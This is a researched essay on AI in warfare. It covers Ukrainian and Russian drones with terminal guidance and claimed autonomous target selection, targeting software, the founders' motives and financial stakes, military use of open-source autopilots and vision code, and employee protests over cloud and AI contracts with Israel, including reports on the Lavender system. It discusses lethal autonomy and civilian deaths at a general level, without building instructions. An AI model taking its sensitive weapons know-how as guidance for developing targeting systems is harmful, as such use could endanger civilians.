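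Ukrainian developers had similar trouble. One manufacturer, who had been testing such drones for almost two years, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked only "mediocrely" on the drones that units flew near the front. Terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to follow moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. A few months earlier, CSIS had reported an average of twice that distance. Differences in cameras could explain much of the gap, since CSIS was describing several products, some with better optics than others.

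The head of another Ukrainian drone company described a problem that terminal guidance cannot solve. Russia had placed many of its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, so a pilot could lose the drone soon after launch, before there was a target to lock on to.

The Institute relied on published statements and footage rather than its own tests, and a few failures are not enough to estimate a failure rate. But some of its evidence came from people who make such drones, who had no obvious reason to criticize the technology.

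Jajcay's statistics allow a rough check on the CSIS figures. If terminal guidance had turned every sortie that his team lost to enemy jamming into a hit, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. To reach the range CSIS gives, the software would have had to save nearly all of those sorties, including ones where the link failed before the pilot had found a target. It might also have raised the hit rate by correcting pilots' mistakes, since even experienced pilots often miss or crash into trees and power lines. It could not have helped with the roughly 10% of sorties in which the drone reached its target but the warhead failed to explode.

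Self-guidance also would not have helped with the missions that never took off because of bad weather, technical faults or known jamming. Jajcay's success rate falls to between 20 and 30% when these are included. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from flying, and few had cameras that worked in the dark.

His more basic complaint was that many hits achieved little. On most sorties, his team attacked something that a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone had already struck. Fewer than one sortie in ten was a precision strike that only an FPV drone could have made. He could not remember hitting any target beyond the range of mortars, whose shells cost less than $100 each. Better guidance would not have changed this as long as commanders kept choosing the same targets. But his account covers one team in one sector over six months, and the technology was already changing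 when he published it.

### Strikes on supply lines in 2026

By the following summer, terminal guidance had become much more common. In July 2026, in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, David Axe (2026) replied that Jajcay had been right at the time, but that the spread of AI guidance had since largely solved the jamming problem. According to Axe, FPV drones were the first to get AI guidance on a large scale, from 2025. Fixed-wing "middle strike" drones followed, and from the spring of 2026 they were regularly hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front.

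This also partly answers Jajcay's complaint about targets, because no mortar can reach a convoy that far away. It is technically plausible too, since even the developer who called the technology raw said it worked on fixed-wing drones.

Over such distances the drone must also navigate without satellite signals. CSIS describes Ukrainian long-range drones that do this by comparing sensor data with stored satellite and terrain images, on routes that often have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. Navigation is a separate task from choosing a target. The Lyutyi drone reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. When CSIS published its study, it could fly parts of its route by itself, but a person still handled most of the final approach.

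There is better evidence that these strikes happen than of how often they succeed. Much of the evidence is video, and Jajcay warned that the impressive FPV attacks on social media are rare exceptions. Axe forecast that AI-assisted middle-strike drones might prove decisive. An analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributed Russia's faltering attacks partly to improved use of drones, but much more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery.

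Recognition software has remained less reliable than tracking. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in trials at the front, drones with AI often missed targets that human pilots could see, even though engineers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company working with Ukraine, said his firm's model identified Russian targets with more than 80% certainty. But a certainty score is the software's own estimate for an object it has already detected, so it does not measure how many tanks the software missed.

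The other side can also disguise its equipment. After Ukrainian drones attacked air bases deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them so that the planes would look less like the pictures stored in a drone's memory.

### Drones that select their own targets

In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed Russian forces flying a group of six drones with wings painted in different colours so they could recognise one another. The Institute for the Study of War did not name the model, but the description fits Russia's V2U. The V2U reportedly carries a three-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres, navigates visually by the terrain, and detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator approving the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six.

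If this is accurate, the V2U is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, and Russia was using it in combat more than a year before most of the public discussion. However, the evidence comes from Ukrainian specialists. They can tell from wreckage what a drone has on board, but it is much harder to show that software, rather than a person before launch, chose what a particular drone hit.

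Ukraine has made similar claims for its own drones. That same month, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced a "mothership" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute considered the mothership's degree of autonomy unclear because it was still in battlefield testing. More recently, soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, could work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). But "without a pilot" might just mean that the drone can finish an attack alone after someone has chosen the target.

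The best-documented case is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained cameras and small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code listing the kinds of target it was trained to attack.

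Three days before the strike, Kostenko (2026) reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that the Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" had warned that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine therefore did not invent the explanation after the deaths. Ukrainian officials say the tests began in May.

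The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones by radio at the end. They do not prove that the drones selected targets, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The claim that they selected targets depends on the code, which Ukrainian officials and experts described. The newspaper's reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians did not appear in the article.

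Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company denied selling it in Russia and said it could not track every resold unit, much as Unitree had said of its robots. CSIS found the same module in the German-made Vector reconnaissance drones that Ukrainian forces use.

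Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Ruberry (2026) went further in his headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. It is debatable, though, whether the drone was autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Russian operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick out something to hit, apparently a propane tank. If the target was the station, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous, because a person had selected the station and the software chose only where to hit it. But the target may have been the tank, which the software had selected.

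The Insider reported that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target, so the three deaths do not seem to have resulted from mistaken identity. A more capable drone might have avoided those three people and blown up a propane tank in a city instead, a danger that whoever sent the drone had already accepted.

Specialists still disagreed in 2026 about whether fully autonomous weapons existed. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that drones which navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot did not exist yet, but one interviewee said that both sides already had the capability and were not using it widely. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by such drones had not arrived, but that hundreds or thousands of them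 could plausibly be operating within a few years. These judgements are compatible if armies are testing autonomous weapons that do not yet work reliably enough for general use. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported deaths from them.

### Targeting software

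Most of the AI in Ukraine's attacks on Russian forces may run on the ground. Ukraine's Delta system collects tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day. It puts enemy positions on a digital map that commanders and many ordinary soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. Drone crews also use Delta to plan missions and avoid hitting their own side.

A linked programme called Vezha streams live drone video, and an AI system called Avengers searches it for military equipment. When CSIS studied them, people still did most of the classifying. The AI mainly moved the busiest video feeds to the top of the list and examined footage that people find difficult, such as blurred pictures from high altitude. Once someone has logged a target, the system can pass it to a unit able to strike. Bondar expected that such tools would soon propose which targets to attack first and with which weapons.

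Other programs supply information to Delta. Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and extracts names and places, and its founder estimates that it cuts human labour by 99%. Zvook uses microphones to detect drones and cruise missiles by their sound, usually within 12 seconds, and CSIS reports a false alarm rate of 1.6%. Zvook supports air defence, so it helps protect people in Ukrainian cities rather than find Russians to attack.

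The American company Palantir also supplies Ukraine. In early 2023 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. That is a large claim from someone selling the product, and it is not evidence of how often Ukrainian officers accept the software's proposals or how carefully they check them first.

Data from Delta also helps to improve the drones. The Ukrainian defence ministry lets vetted companies train recognition software on selected battlefield footage inside a protected system, but they cannot remove the footage. Russia had no comparable system in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, which saw this as a possible advantage for Ukraine. A programmer who labels tanks in old reconnaissance video may therefore be helping to develop future guided weapons.

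### Civilians killed by piloted drones

From February 2022 to April 2025, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine attributed at least 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries to short-range drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of these casualties, killing 334 people and injuring 2,353 (Ukrinform, *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*). The rest occurred in Russian-occupied territory (Global Issues, *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines*, 2025).

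The numbers have since grown. Short-range drones killed 580 civilians in 2025. In July 2026 they killed 111 and injured 710, their highest monthly toll since the full-scale invasion began, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. That was about 27% of all civilian casualties the mission recorded that month. Long-range missiles and drones caused 45% of civilian casualties in May 2026, mostly in cities far from the front, according to UN News (2026).

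Oleniak's *Russia increasingly attacks Ukrainian civilians with drones* reports that most of the harm from short-range drones in the UN's figures to April 2025 came from FPV drones, whose live cameras let a person see where the drone was going. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN mission, told the Kyiv Independent that drones had struck some people "while walking to collect their pensions or working in their gardens". The UN mission has reported that operators deliberately targeted civilians, and it raised concerns about violations of the laws of war after attacks on cars, buses and public streets, according to UN Geneva's *Short-range drones* (2025). Some pilots may instead have mistaken civilians for soldiers in a poor picture, or lost control near the end of the flight.

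A human in the loop therefore protects civilians only if that person is trying to spare them or fears punishment for failing to. Campaigners for human control have usually assumed that at least one of these is true. Where an army tolerates attacks on civilians, a live camera can make such attacks easier, because the pilot can find someone in a garden and follow them.

These figures do not show that autonomous drones would be safer. Piloted drones are far more numerous, and nobody has published the number of launches of each kind, so we cannot compare how often each kills civilians. The same army would also decide what to train its autonomous drones to attack. Recognition software also has trouble with cases that pilots find hard. The National Guard pilot whom Kirichenko cited asked what Ukraine should do if Russian soldiers began dressing as civilians so that drones would ignore them.

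Autonomy could also make deliberate attacks harder to prove. When a pilot kills a civilian, investigators may have video of what the pilot saw and a person to question. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had a computer that its makers had not encrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers already encrypt their guidance software to stop Russia from copying it, and Russian developers have good reason to do the same.

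## The engineers who chose to build weapons for Ukraine

Many of the engineers behind Ukraine's self-guiding drones had never worked on weapons before 2022. They had made pet cameras, written software for foreign clients or shot films. Most of those who have spoken publicly say the invasion changed what they wanted to work on. By April 2026, more than 2,000 military technology start-ups were active in Ukraine, according to The New York Times' *He Made a Gadget to Amuse Pets* (2026). Other programmers never chose to build weapons, but armies also used the free autopilots and vision software they had published years earlier.

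### Yaroslav Azhnyuk and The Fourth Law

Before the war, Yaroslav Azhnyuk divided his time between Kyiv and San Francisco and ran Petcube, whose camera lets owners watch their pets from a phone and play with them using a laser pointer. On the day of the full-scale invasion, he decided to step down as chief executive. "My duty is to protect my country," he recalled thinking in an interview (Stone, 2025, *In conversation with Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law*).

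In 2022 he lobbied the US Congress to arm Ukraine, worked on a project that merged into the government accelerator Brave1, and helped to start D3, a fund that invests in Ukrainian defence companies. In late 2023 he concluded that he could contribute most by making drones autonomous, and founded The Fourth Law to do it. He and his Petcube partners also set up Odd Systems, which makes FPV drones and thermal cameras. At Petcube they had learned how to buy parts, ship goods abroad and manufacture cameras, of which they made more than a million. Their experience with image recognition was also useful, though the software now had to detect vehicles, artillery and soldiers instead of cats and dogs.

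Azhnyuk has given several reasons besides duty. He told Stone that the horrors of Bucha and Mariupol could reach most of continental Europe within 10 to 15 years if Europe did not invest in defence. He told The New York Times that Russia and China had no qualms about AI weapons, so "we could literally regulate ourselves to death."

He also says that full autonomy would make one FPV drone 10,000 times more useful, and he explained the calculation to Stone. Ukraine has fewer than 10,000 drone pilots, but a million people who can use a rifle could operate a drone that flies itself, which would multiply the number of operators by 100. Accuracy would rise from 10% to at least 50%, a fivefold gain. A drone that drops bombs and returns could fly ten missions instead of one, and resistance to jamming and lost signals would at least double the result. Multiplying these gains gives 100 × 5 × 10 × 2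 = 10,000.

The calculation does not measure what one drone can do, because a hundred times as many operators would achieve a hundred times as much only if they had a hundred times as many drones. The last factor probably counts some of the same gain twice, since jamming is a major reason accuracy is so low. Without those two factors the gain is 50 times, and even that assumes a drone survives ten missions. Azhnyuk was still using the 10,000 figure in October 2026, in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

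His forecasts have also been too early. In January 2025 he told Stone that The Fourth Law would deliver complete autonomy that year, at least in limited forms. By July he expected only "singular demos" before the year ended, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. In April 2026 Odd Systems was still testing drones that fly a programmed route and strike targets they identify from a database.

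### NORDA Dynamics, X-Drone and Swarmer

Nazar Bigun, a young physicist, was leading a team of software engineers at a German start-up when Russia invaded. In early 2023 he founded a volunteer group that eventually built 200 FPV drones a month. Pilots told him that jamming was bringing down more and more of the drones, so he and three colleagues started NORDA Dynamics to write terminal guidance software. Their Underdog module could guide a drone over the last 400 metres at first and over the last 2,000 by the summer of 2025, and front-line units had received more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

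Bigun explains his work partly through his family history. The Soviet authorities sent his grandfather to Siberia at 16 because a relative was a Ukrainian nationalist. Bigun often visits the military cemetery in Lviv, which he says motivates him to go on. Yet he admits to more doubts about his product than most founders do. "I think we created the monster," he told the newspaper, adding that he was not sure where it would go.

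Roman Gapachilo began working on drone autonomy after more than 20 years in commercial software, the last seven at Intellias, a large Ukrainian outsourcing firm. He now runs DoD Solution, which makes onboard computers. He said in dev.ua's *Do or die* that Ukrainians would either create these technologies or "disappear as a nation".

The founder of X-Drone, who withholds his name for security reasons, came closest to the fighting. He was born in Soviet Russia, trained as a physicist and spent most of his career in the United States. In 2022 he was arranging technology deals in Kyiv. He joined a neighbourhood defence unit, which gave him a rifle, and fought Russian soldiers near his home. By late 2025, he said, his company had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons.

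Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded Swarmer in May 2023 to let one person control many drones. According to InVenture, Kupriienko argued in 2024 that operators struggle with more than five drones at once, whereas AI could coordinate hundreds. Each drone would plan its own actions and anticipate those of the others. His argument rests more on Ukraine's shortage of soldiers than on jamming. The Fourth Law, a company in the same market, has warned the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor that many products sold as "swarms" involve only basic coordination. The warning was hardly in the company's interest, since it hopes to build swarms itself.

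### Builders from abroad

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded a drone venture that has operated under several names, including Swift Beat. It is now called Perennial Autonomy, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Its Bumblebee quadcopter began combat trials with Ukrainian brigades in the winter of 2024–25, and the company's engineers sent software updates in response to pilots' complaints. The company also makes Merops, which intercepts the long-range Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

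In a 2024 talk at Stanford, Schmidt said he had entered the business after seeing Russian tanks destroy apartment blocks with elderly women and children inside. He also argued, in remarks quoted in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, that cheap AI weapons would make tanks and artillery obsolete and make invading a country by land so punishing that nobody would try. The newspaper compared this to Richard Gatling's hope in 1877 that his rapid-fire gun would reduce the need for large armies. The war in Ukraine only partly supports Schmidt's theory. Drones have helped Ukraine's smaller army blunt Russian assaults, but Russia has the same kinds of drone and has kept attacking.

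Schmidt was already doing military work before the full-scale invasion. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and a national commission on AI and security from 2018 to 2021. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded the Munich company Helsing in 2021, also before the invasion. Reil had run a video game company that grew out of his research at Oxford, Scherf had advised the German defence ministry, and Köhler was a machine-learning engineer. They said that democracies needed better military AI. In February 2025 Helsing announced that it would make 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. That June the investment firm of Daniel Ek, Spotify's co-founder, led a €600 million investment in Helsing, and several bands took their music off Spotify in protest.

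Brian Streem's reasons were more commercial. He ran a New York company that filmed from drones for Hollywood productions, then turned it into a software business, which was running out of money by 2019. An investor at a networking event told him that the US Air Force would want his software. His company, Vermeer, now makes a camera module that lets drones navigate without satellite signals. In early 2024 he took a train to Kyiv and messaged Ukrainian officials on LinkedIn, and by the summer of 2025 his staff were helping soldiers fit the module to drones that strike inside Russia.

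Lorenz Meier started PX4, a free autopilot for drones, as a student at ETH Zurich. He later founded Auterion, which sells software and hardware based on it. In July 2025 Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits for attack drones.

### How open-source work reached weapons

Meier chose this use for his software, but most people who worked on PX4 had no say in it. The Dronecode Foundation, which looks after the project, counts more than 15,000 contributors to its software. PX4's permissive licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and sell the result without publishing the changes or asking the people who wrote it.

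Dronecode has since moved towards military users. In *Community Update* in April 2026, its general manager, Roche, presented a proposal to extend MAVLink, the message format that drones and ground stations use to communicate. The extension would add standard messages for arming munitions, listing targets, ordering fire, correcting the aim and assessing the damage. Meier chairs Dronecode's board, and five of the ten people who contributed most to its projects in 2025 worked for Auterion. Volunteers who object can leave, but the code they have already written stays in the project.

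Vision software spread in much the same way. Pilots of Odd Systems drones use a targeting method called YOLO, short for "you only look once". The name comes from a model that Joseph Redmon, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, published with colleagues in 2015. YOLO locates and identifies objects in a single pass over the image, while earlier programs typically examined many parts of the image separately. This makes it fast enough for live video. Redmon released the code, and other developers have since built many newer versions.

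In 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the risks to privacy. By then he could not take back the work he had already published. The military's interest was already known, since the US Office of Naval Research had helped fund the original model.

### ArduPilot and the strike on Russian bombers

The best-known example is ArduPilot, a free autopilot that began as a hobby project. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, built a self-flying aircraft from a Lego robotics kit in 2007. He released the first versions of ArduPilot in 2009 with Jordi Muñoz, who had won a contest for autonomous drones. Jason Short also helped create it.

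In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones running ArduPilot to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. According to ITC.ua (2025), operators steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and ArduPilot's automatic modes helped keep them flying when the connection lagged or dropped. These modes do the same for hobbyists with a poor signal.

Footage of the attack showed ArduPilot's name on the screen. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported Anderson's reaction: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Short wrote that he would never have predicted it: "I just wanted to make flying robots." ITC.ua described the creators as delighted, but these comments express astonishment more than approval. Short also wrote that the drones had destroyed half of Russia's strategic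 bombers, which was probably far too high. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) reports that US officials estimated about 20 aircraft were hit and 10 of those were destroyed.

The volunteers who maintain ArduPilot already had a rule against such uses. Under the code of conduct that ArduPilot (2018) published seven years earlier, developers promise not to knowingly support the weaponization of systems that use the software. They may not design, test or use armed systems running ArduPilot even in their own time, and the project can ban anyone who does. But the code binds only members of the development team, and Ukraine's security service could download the software without joining.

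The maintainers knew this before the strike. In an earlier discussion on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer acknowledged that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in "numerous" conflicts. He wrote that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. Another participant had always been uneasy that the software could drop bags of flour, since the calculation is the same for a bomb. A third pointed to Ukraine's R18 bomber drone, which runs ArduPilot, and defended people's right to "freedom and sovereignty". When someone asked how well the software resisted jamming in Ukraine, a team member replied that the project took no part in any war and would not discuss military matters.

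The maintainers did not relax the rule after June 2025. The 2018 code was still in force that December, and by February 2026 the project had also instructed AI coding assistants never to generate code that supports weaponization.

A different licence would probably not have prevented the attack either. ArduPilot uses the GPLv3, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code but does not restrict what people do with the software. Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source organisation OpenUK, told Hamill that open-source licences do not distinguish between users or purposes, and that Russia could equally use ArduPilot. A licence with a "no weapons" clause would not count as open source under the usual definition, which does not allow bans on particular fields of use.

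To add the clause, the developers would have needed the consent of everyone who still owned part of the code, and earlier versions would have remained free to use. They would also have had to enforce copyright against a security service planning a secret attack in wartime. Such a clause could deter a company that sells openly and fears a lawsuit, but it would deter Ukrainian and Western companies more than Russian ones.

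Hardware sellers have slightly more power, because they can refuse an order. Holybro, which sells flight controllers, has a *Code of Conduct* that bans sales to Russia and sales for use in weapons. But DJI had a similar policy, and the Ukrainian and Russian armies both bought its drones through intermediaries.

### Keeping a person in control

Most of these builders say that a person should choose the target, and NORDA's Underdog and Schmidt's Bumblebee both require this. Schmidt said in 2024 that a weapon making the decision on its own "would be terrible". Helsing says that a human operator of its HX-2 stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. A person on the loop watches and can intervene but need not approve each attack.

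The Fourth Law's current module guides a drone on its final approach to a target the pilot has chosen, but later steps on the company's public roadmap include "autonomous search and destroy". Azhnyuk says that taking people partly out of the decision is "not as scary as it seems", because a geofence stops the drones from striking outside a set zone. A geofence can protect a town behind the front and the soldiers who launched the drone, but not a civilian inside the zone. It also works only if the drone can determine its position, which is hard when satellite navigation fails.

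X-Drone has moved furthest toward autonomous attacks on people. Its software first attacked objects such as fuel tanks, parked aircraft and radars. The founder now says that some of its quadcopters can attack Russian soldiers with or without a person's approval. A pilot can cancel an attack while the radio link works, but he said that if the link fails, the drones could find and attack targets on their own. Nobody has confirmed that they have done so. The company has also experimented with facial recognition that would let a drone find and kill a particular person.

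Ukrainians had used fully autonomous weapons in combat by 2024, if the account of another engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, is accurate. He said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator and instructions to attack whatever they saw. He said a piloted drone later showed that they had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls his statements the only evidence that a fully autonomous weapon has killed soldiers. The same article reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets.

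The ministry is also pushing for more speed. In March 2026 it founded the Defense Artificial Intelligence Center under Danylo Tsvok, who had led the government's civilian work on AI. In NDTV's *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies*, Tsvok said that Ukraine must make decisions faster than the enemy and that AI is therefore "about our survival". He said the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". In June he told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Cyprus Mail, that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop, but that AI systems could eventually work so fast that people would slow them down.

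How much human approval slows an attack depends on the weapon. An FPV drone often takes more than 20 minutes to reach its target, so ten seconds for approval adds less than 1% to the time. The delay matters far more when an interceptor has seconds to hit a Shahed, or when one operator must judge targets for dozens of drones at once. The argument from speed is therefore strong for air defence, where the target is a machine, and for the swarms that Swarmer wants to build, but weak for the ordinary attack drones that most Ukrainian pilots fly.

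### What the founders stand to gain

Almost everyone quoted above sells what they are defending. Foreign direct investment in Ukrainian defence companies rose from $40 million in 2024 to about $100 million in 2025, according to an official at Brave1. Axon, the American maker of Tasers, invested in The Fourth Law in March 2026. Azhnyuk has called earlier levels of investment "shamefully low" and wants Ukraine to allow arms exports.

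Swarmer listed its shares on the Nasdaq in March 2026, with Erik Prince, founder of the private military company Blackwater, as chairman. The shares closed their first day 520% above the offer price, according to Renaissance Capital, even though Interfax-Ukraine reported that the company had lost $8.53 million in 2025 on revenue of only $0.31 million. Swarmer told investors that drones using its software had flown more than 100,000 combat missions. Its revenue for 2024 and 2025 comes to about $6 per mission. Investors were evidently paying for the combat experience and the hope of later sales, so Swarmer had a strong incentive to make that experience sound impressive. DroneXL (2026) cautioned that the mission figures were the company's own.

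Some of the people promoting the industry also have stakes in one another's companies. D3, the fund that Azhnyuk helped start and that Schmidt backs, owned 10.1% of Swarmer before the listing, and another investor, Green Flag, owned 5.3%. Green Flag's founding partner, Deborah Fairlamb, may well be right when she warns Western embassies that they are dangerously unprepared for AI weapons, but her fund gains if they heed the warning.

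None of this means the founders' patriotism is insincere. Azhnyuk left a successful company before there was any market for what he now sells, and Bigun began by making drones as a volunteer. Russia targets Ukrainian arms factories with missiles, so many companies keep their funding quiet. Engineers also have a personal incentive that founders mention less often. Ukraine exempts many workers at important defence companies from mobilisation, so an engineer may prefer such a job to fighting at the front.

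The founders' accounts of why they changed careers fit what they did, but the hit rates they report, their forecasts and their claims that the West must invest quickly need independent evidence. Even The Fourth Law's support for international rules on military AI, which it calls "a competitive advantage, not a constraint", suits a company that hopes to sell to Western governments. Bigun's remark about a monster is more persuasive because it could only make his product harder to sell. Journalists have also interviewed far more founders than ordinary employees, and their reports hardly mention Ukrainian engineers who turned down weapons work.

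### Russian engineers

Much less is known about why Russian engineers build weapons. Laws Russia passed in March 2022 allow courts to imprison people for criticising its armed forces, so an engineer with doubts has good reason to keep quiet. Euromaidan Press lists several institutions working on military AI, including subsidiaries of the state arms group Rostec, Southern Federal University and the defence ministry's ERA research centre on the Black Sea. Some conscripts with technical degrees do their military service as researchers at ERA.

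Other Russians have clearly volunteered. Aleksandr Lyubimov organises exhibitions of combat drones and works with a nationalist group that trains and equips soldiers. In 2025 he published a 49-page analysis of the Bumblebee, warning that Russia had no effective countermeasure. According to Euromaidan Press, some Russians are also wary of autonomous weapons, particularly because the software might attack their own side.

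In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital minister, told parliament that roughly a tenth of IT companies' employees had left the country and not returned. He said about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, most of them still working for Russian companies. These figures cover the whole industry, and some people probably left to avoid mobilisation or sanctions rather than because they refused to build weapons.

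The government tried to keep the rest with exemptions from military service. It offered young IT workers deferments from conscription in March 2022, and that September it exempted some specialists at approved companies from mobilisation. Staff who relied on these exemptions risked being sent to the front if they resigned, which gave them a strong reason to stay even if their employer took on military work.

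## Protests over cloud and AI contracts with Israel, 2021 to 2025

Employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft pressed their companies to stop supplying Israel's armed forces. The first campaign began in 2021, and the protests grew after October 2023, when Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel went to war in Gaza. By late September 2025 the war had killed more than 65,000 people there, according to Gaza's health ministry, whose count includes civilians and fighters. Google fired about 50 employees over protests in 2024 and kept its contract. Microsoft also fired protesters, but in September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit.

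### What the companies sold

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply Israel's government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI tools. Google told The Intercept (2024) that the work was not aimed at classified or military computing relevant to weapons or intelligence. But Israel required two of its state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, to buy cloud services through Nimbus.

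Google has also said that the contract is subject to its ordinary terms of service, which forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury. But according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), the Israeli government's overview of the contract states that "adjusted" terms replace the ordinary ones, and that the government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue. Israel's finance ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential. In December 2020, before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to accept a non-negotiable agreement that Israel could change on its own.

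Microsoft lost its bid for Nimbus, but dozens of Israeli military units kept buying its Azure cloud services under separate contracts. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reports, based on commercial records, that the military used 64 times as much of Azure's AI services in March 2024 as in the month before the war. In the war's first year, about half of the military's use of these AI services was translation and a quarter was OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which Microsoft resold. The defence ministry also paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of help from Microsoft's engineers between October 2023 and June 2024.

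### The targeting systems reported in Gaza

Staff objected to these sales partly because of press reports on how Israel chose its targets. In November 2023 and April 2024, +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described two targeting systems, the Gospel, which proposed buildings to bomb, and Lavender, which scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that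 analysts had to verify each target independently.

Neither system is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, because a person approved each attack. But if the officers' account is accurate, that approval was a very weak safeguard.

There is evidence that American companies' cloud services handled intelligence that could feed into targeting, though nobody has shown that Lavender or the Gospel ran on them. Ofek, the air force unit that manages the "target bank", a database of possible targets for airstrikes, used Azure. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the military could check intelligence held on Azure against its own AI targeting systems. Lazare writes in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that military sources told +972 and Local Call that data in Amazon's cloud had, on rare occasions, helped to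 confirm assassinations from the air.

The leaked records do not show what each unit did with the translation service or GPT-4 model it bought, so engineers who worked on such services had reason to suspect they were contributing to airstrikes but no way to find out.

### No Tech for Apartheid and the dismissals at Google

Google and Amazon workers founded No Tech for Apartheid in 2021 to oppose Nimbus. In an anonymous open letter that October, more than 90 workers at Google and more than 300 at Amazon warned that the technology would allow more surveillance of Palestinians and help Israel expand its settlements. Google's outside consultants had also advised the company that Israel could use its cloud services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

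The war made the campaign more confrontational. In March 2024 Google dismissed an engineer who had interrupted a speech by the head of its Israeli business. On 16 April, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week.

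Google's head of security, Chris Rackow, told staff that the protesters had taken over offices, defaced property, stopped colleagues from working and made them feel threatened. The campaign replied that Google had also dismissed people who only watched. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in the disruption.

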